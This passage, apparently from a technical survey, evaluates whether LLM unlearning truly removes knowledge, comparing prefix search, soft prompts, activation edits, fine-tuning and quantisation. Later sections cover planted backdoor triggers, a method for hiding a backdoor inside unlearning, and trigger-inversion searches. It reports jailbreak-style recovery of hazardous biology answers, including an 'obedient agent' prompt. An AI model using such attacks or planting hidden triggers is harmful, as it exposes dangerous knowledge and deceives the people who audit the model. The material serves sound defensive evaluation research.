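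Some of the apparent resistance came from damage to the models' general ability. Models unlearned with gradient difference, TAR, RepNoise or a version of RMU with adversarial training resisted the changed prompts, but they also did worse than their base models on a short version of MMLU. A model that has trouble with any exam will also have trouble with biology questions, whatever prompt the search finds, so a failed search should be reported with a measure of the model's general ability.

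A claim that one unlearning method is more robust than another needs to specify the attack, the model and the data, because the ranking can change with each. In the tests by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, BLADE resisted the two handwritten jailbreak prompts best, however many authors it had to forget. On reworded questions, it did best on the model with 1 billion parameters but was about level with PDU on the one with 3 billion. In REBEL's results, NPO and SimNPO also ranked in opposite orders on TOFU and WMDP.

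### Designing a search whose failure means something

The most useful addition to a search is a positive control, a model known to have the content. The tester runs the search on the base model with the same questions, target outputs and budget. If GCG can't make the base model print a long answer about the novelist, its failure on the unlearned model is uninformative.

Success on the base model is only a minimum requirement, because that model may give the answer without an adversarial prompt. A harder control is a model that has the content but doesn't output it. The tester could make one by training the base model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the content to be forgotten, or by applying a method like Nullify, which leaves the weights intact. The share of these suppressed answers that the search recovers estimates its sensitivity, s.

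This estimate turns a clean result into a limit on what remains. Suppose that the search tests n questions drawn at random from the forget set and recovers none. If f is the share of questions whose answers are still in the model, the search should recover a share f × s, and the earlier formula limits that share to about 3/n. So

f ≤ 3 / (n × s)

With 100 questions and s = 0.2, up to 15% of the answers could remain. With s = 0.02, the formula gives 150%, so the test rules out nothing. The calculation assumes that the search works as well on the unlearned model as on the control, which is doubtful if the unlearning has made gradients uninformative or filled the activations with noise. A tester can reduce this risk by using several controls, each made to withhold the content in a different way.

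A full test could then go as follows:

1. Fix the questions, the success criterion and the total budget before the search begins, and set some questions aside.
2. Run the search on the positive controls. If it fails there, improve it before going on.
3. Search the unlearned model from 10 to 20 random starts. Use at least two methods with different weaknesses, such as GCG and one-position random search, and try strings both before and after the question.
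4. Sample many replies to each of the best prompts, with the settings that the deployed model will use.
5. Count the questions that at least one prompt recovers.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on a retrained model.

Step 5 measures union coverage, the share of questions that at least one prefix recovers. Suppose we try three prefixes on ten held-out questions. Prefix A recovers questions 1, 2 and 3, prefix B recovers 3 and 4, and prefix C recovers 7 and 8. The best prefix recovers 30% and the average is 23%, but together they recover 60%. The union is the right figure for an attacker who can try all three. It is also the easiest to inflate, because every extra prefix adds lucky guesses, so it should be reported with the same count from a retrained model.

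A report of a failed search should give the number of strings scored, forward and backward passes, starts, and sampled replies. The search budget need not be large. Chen and colleagues' gradient-free search made 32 random variations of a prefix in each of 1,000 rounds. It used 64,000 forward passes, half of them on the unrelated model, and took about three minutes per prefix for a model with 3 billion parameters on one H100, a powerful GPU. At that speed, 20 starts would take an hour. A search for a universal prefix would take longer, roughly in proportion to the number of questions used to score it.

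A curve of success against budget is more informative than the final score. The formula behind leak@k can be used to calculate this curve from restarts as well as from sampled replies. If 2 of 20 runs find a working prefix, the estimated chance of finding one is 10% with a single run, 45% with five and 76% with ten. A tester who made only one run would most likely report that the search failed.

If union coverage is still rising when the budget runs out, a larger budget would probably find more, and the final score is a lower bound on what an attacker could recover. If the curve has levelled off, the search has found about all it can. The content may be gone, or it may be out of reach of these methods, as it was for sampling on the NPO version of Zephyr. More runs of the same method can't show which is true, but a different search method can help.

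## Do other tests find what prefixes miss?

Besides changing the prompt, a tester who has an unlearned model's weights can feed it input vectors that don't correspond to any text, read or alter its activations, or train it a little further. Some of these tests recover more knowledge than a prefix does, but they also give the tester more ways to accidentally supply the model with the knowledge being tested. Most are impossible for someone who can only send text.

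### Seven tests of the same questions

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues ran several tests on three altered versions of Zephyr, using the same 1,273 hazardous biology questions. The figures are accuracy in per cent. The base model scores 64.4 and guessing scores 25:

| Test | What the tester changes | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
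| Plain question | Nothing | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading intermediate layers | Nothing | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Adapted GCG prefix | Prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting 1% to 2.5% of the weights | Weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Training on 10 retain-set examples | Weights | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Training on 5 forget-set examples | Weights | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Removing a direction from the activations | Activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

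The prefix left the RMU model about ten points below the base model, and the last three tests closed most or all of that gap. With this many questions, the standard error of a score is about 1.4 points, so the differences among those three tests could be noise.

For NPO, removing a direction did no better than the prefix, and it cut the model's MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%. Removing a direction probably undoes RMU so completely because RMU, unlike NPO, pushes activations towards one fixed vector.

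### Reading and altering activations

A language model converts the activations of its last layer into token probabilities. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers to show which answer has the highest probability partway through the computation. The tester only needs to read the activations, not change the model, so this test has almost no way to add knowledge.

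The readout can miss knowledge that is still there. At the best layer, it read only 31.8% of the answers from the RMU model, although the same weights gave 64.7% once Łucki and colleagues removed a direction. In the base model, the right answers become readable at layer 19. RMU's noise enters by layer 7, so the answers probably never form in the later layers. For the refusal-trained model, the readout did about as well as the prefix, perhaps because that model computes the answer before it computes the refusal.

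To remove a direction, a tester must be able to change the model's activations while it runs. The directions in these results came from a comparison with the base model, so they could in principle have carried information from it. But each direction is an average over many questions, which leaves little room for separate answers to a thousand other questions.

Another approach disturbs the activations to see what comes out. In their 2025 auditing framework, Chen and colleagues compared this method, ActPert, with five kinds of prompt-based test, including GCG. ActPert adds slight random noise to the embeddings of the words that name the forgotten subject, such as "Harry Potter". It does this several times and calculates

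δ = A − average of Â

where A is a layer's activations for the original question and Â its activations for a noisy copy. The difference δ roughly captures how the name affects that layer. ActPert then feeds δ back into the activations while the model writes its answer. The method doesn't use the correct answer, so it has little opportunity to inject it.

ActPert recovered more than prompts did from some unlearned models but not all. On RWKU, the benchmark about real people, it beat every prompt-based test on all six Llama 3 models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO. For the gradient ascent model that had to forget 30 people, ActPert raised the average ROUGE score from 0.274 to 0.538, while GCG raised it to 0.405. The original model scored 0.794. But for a model trained to refuse questions about the same 30 people, ActPert raised the score only from 0.456 to 0.525, while a prompt telling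 the model to play an absolutely obedient agent raised it to 0.805. The same prompt also beat ActPert on the Harry Potter model, by 0.779 to 0.650.

Some of these scores can't measure recovery. The three NPO models scored about 0.87 on plain questions, higher than the original model before unlearning. When ActPert raises such a score to 0.94, it may be changing how the model phrases its replies. The method is also sensitive to its settings. In a test of one TOFU model with only 16 questions, the score ranged from 0.394 to 0.590 depending on the layer, compared with 0.503 for plain questions.

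### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is a prefix or suffix made of soft tokens, so the tester can improve it in small steps instead of swapping whole tokens. The tester needs the model's weights and a way to feed it embeddings.

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) used soft prompts on the Llama 2 model trained to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 questions with short answers and aimed for an affirmative opening that did not contain the answer. This precaution matters because soft tokens can easily inject an answer.

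| Model and test | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original model, plain question | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, plain question | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random replies per question | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, best soft prompt | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, soft prompts and random replies combined | 38.2% |

The comparison favors the best soft prompt, which seems to recover nearly everything. The original model had one attempt at each question, whereas a soft prompt counted as successful if the right keyword appeared in any of many replies, including text decoded from intermediate layers. When only the last layer was decoded, the best success rate was 25.5%. The combined test scored higher than the original model, which shows how much repeated attempts can add. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether aiming for an affirmative opening makes the model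 invent more answers.

The best evidence that knowledge survives unlearning is that a soft prompt optimised on a quarter of the questions recovered the answers to 28.6% of the rest. Ordinary sampling recovered nearly as many, so this doesn't show that soft prompts find more.

Longer soft prompts did worse. In the best setup, the rate fell from 30.9% with one or five soft tokens to 25.5% with 20. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the soft prompt gets better at forcing the affirmative opening but the model does not go on to give the right answer.

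On TOFU, a model unlearned with gradient ascent had a word-overlap score of 0.28, which soft prompts raised to about 0.5. However, Llama 2 scored 0.36 on a similar measure before it had seen any of the invented authors, with only one attempt per question. Gradient ascent can also leave a model producing gibberish, so a soft prompt that only restored fluent sentences would raise the score too. The experiment needs the same attack on a retrained model for comparison.

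### When fine-tuning revives and when it teaches

Fine-tuning means training the model further, usually on a small amount of data. When it brings back removed content, researchers call it relearning. The tester needs the model's weights or a service that fine-tunes the model for customers. Fine-tuning is the test that could most obviously add knowledge to the model, so the choice of training data matters.

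Feng and colleagues attribute the 62.4% for RMU to training on five retain-set examples. The original table lists 62.4% for five forget-set examples and 61.6% for ten retain-set examples. This matters because the model could learn some of the removed subject from forget-set text, whereas retain-set text covers other biology.

In this case, the training data was probably too small to have taught the model the answers. Training on the five forget-set examples raised accuracy by 32.5 points, or about 414 more correct answers. Five short texts can't contain that many separate facts, and training on ten texts from outside the forget set helped almost as much. Most of the knowledge must already have been in the weights, unless the training mainly made the model better at taking tests.

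Training on 1,000 retain-set examples restored the scores of all three models, including the NPO model. That weakens the case that NPO had removed knowledge more deeply, but training on 1,000 examples is also more likely to teach the models something new instead of revealing what they still knew. For the NPO and refusal-trained models, the training examples were multiple-choice questions, so they could have taught the models to answer such questions again.

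An experiment on TOFU shows that teaching is a real risk. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten about each of the 200 invented authors. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions and tested it on others. Accuracy rose significantly, although by their account the test questions concerned different people and the training should not have helped.

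Phi-1.5 could not have been recalling anything about these authors. Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to regularities in TOFU that let a model guess facts about one author from facts about others. For example, if an author's genre is usually related to their country, a model can learn that pattern and apply it to an author it hasn't seen. Practice with the question format may also have helped. In either case, a tester who trained an unlearned TOFU model on the retain set and saw the same rise could mistake it for recovered knowledge.

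The format of the training data also affects the result. Feng and colleagues took an NPO model that had unlearned from multiple-choice questions and an RMU model that had unlearned from full documents. Each tended to relearn from fewer examples when the new data had the same format as the unlearning data, so a test that uses a different format could miss surviving knowledge. Fine-tuning restored the accuracy of the models' letter choices, but not of the answer texts to which they assigned the highest probability, particularly for NPO. Scoring only the letters could therefore overstate how much knowledge survived.

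The remedy is to give a retrained model the same fine-tuning. If both models improve equally, they learned the material from the fine-tuning. If the unlearned model recovers after ten examples and the retrained model needs thousands, the unlearned model had retained something that made relearning much faster.

### Does fine-tuning bound what prompts can recover?

Feng and colleagues also state that fine-tuning sets an upper bound on the success of other adversarial tests, because changing the weights gives the attacker the most flexibility. If this is true, the fine-tuning result would limit how much a failed prefix search might have missed.

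The best possible attack with access to the weights is at least as good as the best possible prefix, because someone who can change the weights can also leave them alone and search for a prefix. But a tester runs one particular fine-tuning attack, which may be far from the best.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for the practical version in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model as they applied each method. A publicly released model brought the total to 65. They then ran five kinds of prompt attack, including GCG and BEAST, and six attacks on the activations or weights. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

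Here are the results for the best version of some of the methods, with accuracy in per cent:

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting (a relative of RMU) | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR (trained to resist fine-tuning) | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Che and colleagues present this as an empirical pattern that gives a conservative estimate, not as a guarantee. The base model, which is not one of the 65, is an exception, since a prompt gained five points there and the other attacks gained only one. When the UK AI Security Institute ran a prompt attack that most of the researchers could not see, fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models instead of 64.

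The 65 models are also not fully independent evidence, since most are successive versions from the same eight training runs and all derive from one base model. The pattern also depends on how good the prompt attacks were. The best one took RMU only to 34%, whereas the adapted GCG prefix took an RMU version of Zephyr to 53.9%. The base models differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but stronger prompts might well have narrowed the gap.

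Even where the bound holds, it can be too loose to help. For representation rerouting, the best prompt reached 28% and the strongest other attack reached 66%. A developer who keeps the weights private learns only that some untried prompt might score between the two. A low upper bound would be more informative, but the model with the lowest, TAR, often produces text that isn't fluent. It scores 0.12 on MT-Bench, a test of written answers, versus 0.78 for the base model.

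Milder tampering may better predict a model's vulnerability to prompts. Across the 65 models, deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text tended to work better on the models that were more vulnerable to prompts. This held for the institute's attack too, though less strongly. Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict how well the worst prompt attack would do on each model. Including attacks on the activations or weights among the four raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83, a modest improvement over using prompt attacks alone.

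### Does resistance to relearning carry over to prompts?

Fan and colleagues benchmark twelve unlearning methods, treating prompt attacks and two kinds of fine-tuning as different stresses. The prompt attack is the adapted GCG prefix. One kind of fine-tuning uses the forget set itself. The other uses unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics and judging the tone of film reviews, to imitate a customer adapting the model for ordinary work.

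Fine-tuning on the forget set damaged unlearning more than fine-tuning on unrelated tasks did. The NPO family was more resistant to fine-tuning on the forget set, but RMU resisted fine-tuning on unrelated tasks better than NPO when Fan and colleagues scored the models by multiple choice. A developer who tested NPO only by fine-tuning on the forget set could therefore miss the risk that a customer's harmless fine-tuning revives the content.

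Resistance to prefixes correlated more closely with resistance to attacks using the forget set than with resistance to attacks using unrelated tasks. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because prefix and forget-set attacks both search for the worst case using material from the forgotten subject. They also offer a less reassuring explanation for the NPO family's resistance, which is that these models have lost some of their ability to generate text, so a prefix can draw less out of them.

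Several methods add training designed to resist relearning. NPO+SAM seeks weights where small changes barely affect the forget loss, and NPO+IRM encourages forgetting that survives training on other data. Both resisted fine-tuning and prefixes better than plain NPO, and TAR resisted both better than RMU. This evidence suggests that methods that better resist relearning usually also better resist adversarial prompts.

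The exception is RMU+LAT, which trains RMU against disturbances of the activations, much as AdvNPO does for NPO, but showed no consistent improvement over RMU under either fine-tuning or prefixes. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the training protecting only against small disturbances near the ones it used. Che and colleagues found a similar result, with their best attack gaining 32 points on RMU+LAT and 31 on RMU.

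TAR's gains may not be worth having, because some of its resistance to prefixes may come from damage to the model. Fan and colleagues also found that it answered open questions much worse than RMU. The same may be true of "I don't know" training with an added term to preserve ordinary answers. Prefixes barely weakened it, but it had the worst overall balance of forgetting and general ability among the twelve methods.

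Fan and colleagues also tested quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Rounding uses no text, so it can't teach the model anything. On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, rounding an NPO model to four bits lowered its score on retained text from 55.3 to 48.8 but raised its score on questions about the removed text from 2.1 to 30.3. This rise is strong evidence that unlearning had left some of the content in the weights. But rounding recovered nothing from the NPO model on WMDP, and it lowered the RMU models' scores on removed content on both benchmarks, so failing to recover content this way is little evidence that the content is gone.

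### Matching the test to the threat

If the public can reach a model only through a text interface, the most direct tests are prefixes, rewordings and repeated sampling, because an outsider could try them too. The developer can still fine-tune a private copy as an indirect check. If fine-tuning recovers little of what the model was meant to unlearn, and the model otherwise works well, prompts will probably recover little too. If fine-tuning recovers a lot, the developer should search harder for prompts, because the result doesn't show whether a prompt would work. When the provider also lets customers fine-tune the model, fine-tuning becomes a direct test, and it should include training on unrelated data.

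A failed prefix search offers little reassurance about a model whose weights are released, because anyone who downloads it can also train it, round its weights or alter its activations. On RMU, training the model and removing a direction from its activations both recovered more than the prefix did, while rounding recovered nothing. A tester should therefore try fine-tuning on both forget-set and unrelated data, as well as changes to the activations suited to the unlearning method. The practical measure is how much less data and computing an attacker needs than with a model that never had the knowledge. It matters less here whether training revives the content or teaches it, since the attacker ends up with it either way.

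That distinction matters when a person has asked for their data to be deleted and the developer must show that none remains. Testing with five forget-set examples would be a poor choice, because they might contain the records in question. Reading the model's activations and quantising it are better first checks because neither adds any text. The developer can then test a universal prefix on held-out questions. If any of these tests gives a positive result, the developer still needs to run the same test on a retrained model.

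## Can prefix search show that a planted trigger is gone?

Developers sometimes want to remove a behaviour rather than knowledge. Suppose that an attacker trains a model to answer in French whenever a prompt contains the invented phrase "amber lantern kettle", and the developer later trains the model to ignore the phrase. The phrase is a planted trigger. A tester who wants to check the repair has three things to find out:

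- whether the exact trigger still works
- whether variants work, such as the same phrase a few words further into the prompt or with one word changed
- whether some other input makes the model answer in French.

A tester who knows the trigger can easily try the exact phrase and its variants on a few hundred ordinary prompts. A prefix search looks for other inputs. It can show that some input still produces the behaviour, but it is a poor way to find out whether the trigger itself still works.

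### Why a found prefix may not be the trigger

A search for a prefix that produces a French reply scores each string by how probable it makes French text, so any other string with the same effect scores as well as the attacker's phrase. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the example of "Respond Spanish:", which makes an ordinary model answer in Spanish although nobody planted it.

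They trained a few hundred backdoored models, including models of 1 to 70 billion parameters that stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. They then tried a dictionary of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens on each model. The planted trigger usually had a high attack success rate, but so did many tokens that nobody had planted. On Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only near the middle. The backdoor training seems to have made these models easier to jailbreak in general. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger draw harmful replies from backdoored models.

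The tester therefore needs to run the same search on a clean model, as with removed knowledge. The best choice is a copy of the base model given the same extra training without the poisoned examples, because extra training alone can weaken refusals. If the search succeeds much more often on the repaired model than on the clean one, the poisoned training probably still affects it, though the effect may be a general weakness rather than a working trigger.

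Replaying each found prefix on the clean model is also useful, because a prefix that works there is a generic way to get French output. A prefix that fails there may still be unrelated to the trigger, since searches often find strings that work on only one set of weights.

### Unlearning with a backdoor built in

An attacker can also plant a trigger during unlearning itself, so that the model seems to have forgotten some content until the trigger restores it. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting to Forget*, consider someone who unlearns an open model and releases it with the claim that the content is gone. This person copies a tenth of the forget set, puts a trigger in front of each copied example, and trains the model to retain its old answers on those copies:

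minimise: forget loss (forget set) + γ × retain loss (retain set and triggered copies)

where γ sets the weight of the retain loss. The full method adds a term that adjusts the model's internal values at the first few token positions. With the trigger, these should match the original model's values, and without it, those of an honestly unlearned model.

In the main experiments, the trigger was a short phrase stating the current year. The table gives results for the Harry Potter part of MUSE, on a 7-billion-parameter model. The question score measures answers about the books, and the verbatim score measures word-for-word continuation:

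| Model | Questions: no trigger | Questions: trigger | Verbatim: no trigger | Verbatim: trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.8 | 46.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| NPO | 23.9 | 23.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with backdoor | 24.4 | 55.5 | 0.0 | 90.7 |
| RMU | 18.7 | 18.7 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| RMU with backdoor | 27.5 | 44.8 | 10.9 | 67.3 |

Without the trigger, the backdoored NPO model is almost indistinguishable on these scores from the NPO model with no backdoor. The backdoored RMU model is easier to tell apart from its counterpart. The trigger's effect also varies with the content. On the news part of MUSE, the trigger raised the backdoored RMU model's question score only from 42.1 to 43.7. On hazardous biology questions, it raised the score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with the RMU backdoor from 34.6% to 69.8%, compared with 80% before unlearning.

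A prefix search might recover the books from a model with a planted trigger, but that wouldn't reveal the backdoor. Searches also recover content from unlearned models that have no backdoor, so the tester would have to run the same search on such a model, unlearned with NPO or RMU, and compare the results. Even a higher success rate on the suspect model would show only that more content was recoverable, and the string found might share no words with the trigger.

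### Moving the trigger by a few tokens

The backdoor worked well only when the attacker trained it with the trigger at the start of the prompt. When the year phrase was in the middle or at the end during both training and testing, the NPO model's verbatim score with the trigger was 1.5 or 0.5, compared with 90.7 at the start. Ordinary backdoors are much less sensitive to position. One that Shang and colleagues planted in a chat model without any unlearning succeeded on 98% to 100% of examples in three of four tasks, wherever they put the trigger.

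They explain this in terms of attention, which a language model uses to combine information from earlier tokens as it processes each new one. Models tend to give the first few tokens far more weight than their meaning warrants, and researchers call these positions attention sinks. A trigger placed there can influence how the model processes everything that follows. That influence has to be strong because unlearning trains the model to suppress the same text when the trigger is absent.

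As a test, Shang and colleagues blocked attention to the first eight positions. The verbatim score with the trigger fell from 90.7 to 0.14, and the question score from 55.5 to 40.8. This is weaker support than it seems, because the trigger occupies most of those positions. Blocking them stops later positions from attending to the trigger, which would disable it whether or not attention sinks matter.

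They then left the NPO model's weights unchanged and altered the trigger:

| Trigger in the test | Question score | Verbatim score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase at the start | 55.5 | 90.7 |
| 3 irrelevant tokens before it | 42.1 | 1.4 |
| 4 irrelevant tokens before it | 30.1 | 1.0 |
| 7 irrelevant tokens before it | 27.6 | 1.0 |
| Reworded, at the start | 50.9 | 89.2 |
| Abbreviated, at the start | 52.6 | 89.3 |

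Rewording or abbreviating the trigger phrase hardly mattered, but putting three tokens in front of it almost eliminated word-for-word recall. A tester who knew the trigger but typed it after a system prompt could wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone, when anyone with the weights could still recover the text by putting the trigger first.

A tester who measured only verbatim recall would have missed a working backdoor, because with three tokens in front of the trigger, the question score was still 42.1, close to the original model's 45.8. These figures come from one model and one choice of irrelevant tokens, and the distance at which a trigger fails may differ with others. A careful test would try the trigger at every offset from zero to about ten tokens, with and without the chat format, and report both scores.

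Standard GCG puts its string after the prompt, so it can miss a trigger that works only near the start of the input. A search over long prefixes can miss it too, because the trigger could appear in the middle of a prefix, too far from the start to work. A search for such a trigger should therefore include short prefixes at the very beginning of the input.

### Do forgotten words act as triggers?

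Ordinary unlearning may create something like a trigger without any attacker. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes unlearning as accidental backdoor training. Words from the forget set act as the trigger, and they switch on the disruption that the model learned during unlearning. In RMU, for example, training links those words to a random vector. If one of the words appears in a harmless question, it should disrupt that answer too.

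To test this, they took questions from MMLU, the general academic exam, and replaced one wrong option in each with a term common in the WMDP forget set, the name of the virus that causes COVID-19. The right answer was still among the options. They also tested a remedy, random noise augmentation (RNA), which adds small random noise to the reference activations or outputs that the retain term tells the model to match. The figures are accuracy in per cent for versions of Zephyr, and KL and MSE are two forms of the retain term:

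| Model | Ordinary MMLU | With the forget-set term | With the term, after RNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.4 | 59.8 | Not applicable |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| NPO with MSE | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| NPO with KL | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| SimNPO with KL | 55.9 | 33.3 | 41.9 |
| DPO with MSE | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |

The base model did slightly better with the odd option, perhaps because it was easy to rule out. Every unlearned model did worse, and one did no better than guessing. These results are good evidence that a forget-set word can disrupt answers on unrelated subjects. They also fit what Łucki and colleagues saw in RMU, where one sensitive word caused noise for the rest of the text.

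Dang and colleagues go further and conclude that unlearning hides knowledge instead of erasing it. The MMLU experiment cannot show this, because a model that had completely lost the knowledge might still react badly to the word. The prefix and fine-tuning results are better evidence.

The mathematical part of the account treats the effect of a forget-set word as random noise in the activations. It predicts that a longer random vector in RMU will make harmless questions more fragile, and the experiments agree. The guarantee for RNA is much weaker. The theorem gives the probability that RNA cancels the effect of the word as approximately

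1/2 − (1/π) · arctan[√(η/ν) / (1 + r)]

where η is the variance of the noise from the word, ν is the variance of the noise that RNA adds, and r is the ratio of the loss gradient with the word to the gradient without it. With η = ν and r = 1, this is about 0.35, and it can never exceed one half. The measured improvements are therefore a better argument for RNA than the theorem. RNA also has a cost, because the treated models relearned the removed knowledge faster when Dang and colleagues fine-tuned them on forget-set text.

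### Removing one trigger can disable others

A developer who knows of one planted trigger may worry that there are others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model to ignore one trigger can suppress several more. The experiments used six models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had up to eight backdoors, in four pairs: switching to French or German, writing positive or negative text, printing one of two fixed sentences, and writing in capitals or lower case. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words.

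The experiment had four steps:

1. Plant the backdoors with 50 steps of training, in which each trigger appears in 1% of the texts, followed by its behaviour. (The third family, Gaperon, already had French and German backdoors from its original training.)
2. Choose one trigger and train for 20 steps on new text. In 1% of the texts, the trigger appears but the ordinary continuation follows.
3. As a control, train another copy for 20 steps on text without any triggers.
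4. Add each trigger to 1,000 unseen texts and measure how often its behaviour appears.

On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training against the German trigger or either letter-case trigger also suppressed the French trigger. Training against one of the fixed-sentence triggers left the French trigger almost unchanged. The control training did not weaken the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the effect. In Gaperon, removing either language trigger disabled the other. Removing the lower-case trigger weakened both, even though only the language triggers dated from the original training.

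The fixed sentences were the main exception. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their average success rate stayed near 100% after training against the other kinds of trigger, and removing one of the two sentences did not reliably remove the other. So even if a developer removes the French backdoor and finds that the German one is gone too, the model may still print an attacker's sentence when triggered.

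Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing how each removal changes the model. For every component ℓ, they measure the average change in activations on text containing a given trigger, then add up the differences between two removals:

distance = Σ |change in ℓ from removing A − change in ℓ from removing B|

The distance is small when removing the German trigger changes the model's response to the French trigger in nearly the same way as removing the French trigger does. In those cases, the French backdoor usually stops working. The rank correlation between distance and remaining success was 0.88 to 0.95 on the Llama and Qwen models, and about 0.7 on Gaperon. These figures combine successive steps of the same training runs, so the points aren't independent, and every run starts with a large distance and working triggers. The correlations therefore probably overstate how well the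 distance would predict the outcome of a new removal.

A simpler explanation is that the model learned to ignore any sequence of three odd words. Bouger and colleagues tested this by replacing the trigger for positive text with ten owl emoji. Removing the emoji trigger noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French trigger hardly affected the emoji one. The triggers' shared form therefore can't explain everything, but one pair of triggers is little evidence about the many forms an attacker could choose.

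One proposal is for developers to plant and remove their own backdoors, in the hope of disabling any that an attacker has added. The success rates cover only the exact triggers, so moved or reworded versions might still work afterwards. Without some way to find an unknown backdoor's trigger, the developer also couldn't confirm that the backdoor was gone.

### How often does a search recover an unknown trigger?

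Trigger inversion, the search for an unknown trigger, is easiest when the searcher knows exactly what output the trigger causes. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) reports that a search method called SODA recovered example triggers in under 1,000 iterations when given the output logits, the raw scores behind the model's next-token probabilities. A defender who has never seen the model respond to the trigger doesn't have those scores.

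More realistic searches know only the kind of behaviour to look for. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compares a method called CSO with a baseline called ML on four models of 0.6 to 12 billion parameters:

| Planted trigger | CSO | ML |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Two tokens | 14 to 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Three tokens | 24 to 30 of 30 | 7 to 19 of 30 |

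The paper describes the two-token figures as numbers of runs. But each total is ten times the number of tokens in the trigger, so the figures may instead count individual tokens recovered across ten runs. If so, 24 of 30 would mean that the search recovered the whole phrase in four to eight of the ten runs. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which tests the same approach on text classifiers, also finds that the baselines fall furthest behind on a three-token trigger.

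A search can list the trigger among its candidates without showing which one it is. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), the planted token was among the top five candidates on all five poisoned models but never came first. On some models, unplanted words such as "relief" and "honest" ranked above it. *Patronus* (2025) also found unintended triggers in its search results, and suggests they arose when several triggers were planted together during training.

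Hughes and colleagues had much less success with models trained to drop their refusals. GCG recovered the planted trigger in 0% of cases, although it found other strings that made the models comply. Adding a reward for changing the internal direction associated with refusal produced stronger jailbreaks, but recovery stayed at 0%. The low rate may be due to the behaviour being triggered, since many other strings can also overcome a refusal.

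A third method recovered the trigger 42% of the time. It scans single tokens and uses second derivatives of the model's output to measure how sharply each token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. It requires access to the model's weights and is not designed to find triggers longer than one token.

All these searches assume that the defender knows what behaviour to look for. Hughes and colleagues argue that defence is impossible otherwise, because a model contains countless harmless associations that work like triggers. Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, is designed to work without that knowledge. It samples text from the model, which may include memorised poisoned examples, then looks for recurring strings and ranks them as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner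 reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code.

That approach is less promising when the trigger is a subject or a tone instead of fixed words. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on detecting backdoors, lists related difficulties for trigger inversion, including complex triggers and multiple triggers that lead to the same output.

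At these recovery rates, a failed search is weak evidence that a trigger is gone. Starting from even odds that a trigger remains, the earlier formula for failed searches gives a probability of 50% after a failed GCG search and 37% after a failed second-derivative scan.

A tester can estimate how reliable the search is for a particular model by planting known triggers in copies of it, training the copies to ignore some of them, and running the search on all the copies. The triggers still active show how often the search finds a real one, and the repaired copies show how often it raises a false alarm. An attacker may have chosen a kind of trigger that the tester did not plant, so the chance of finding it could be much lower than the estimate.
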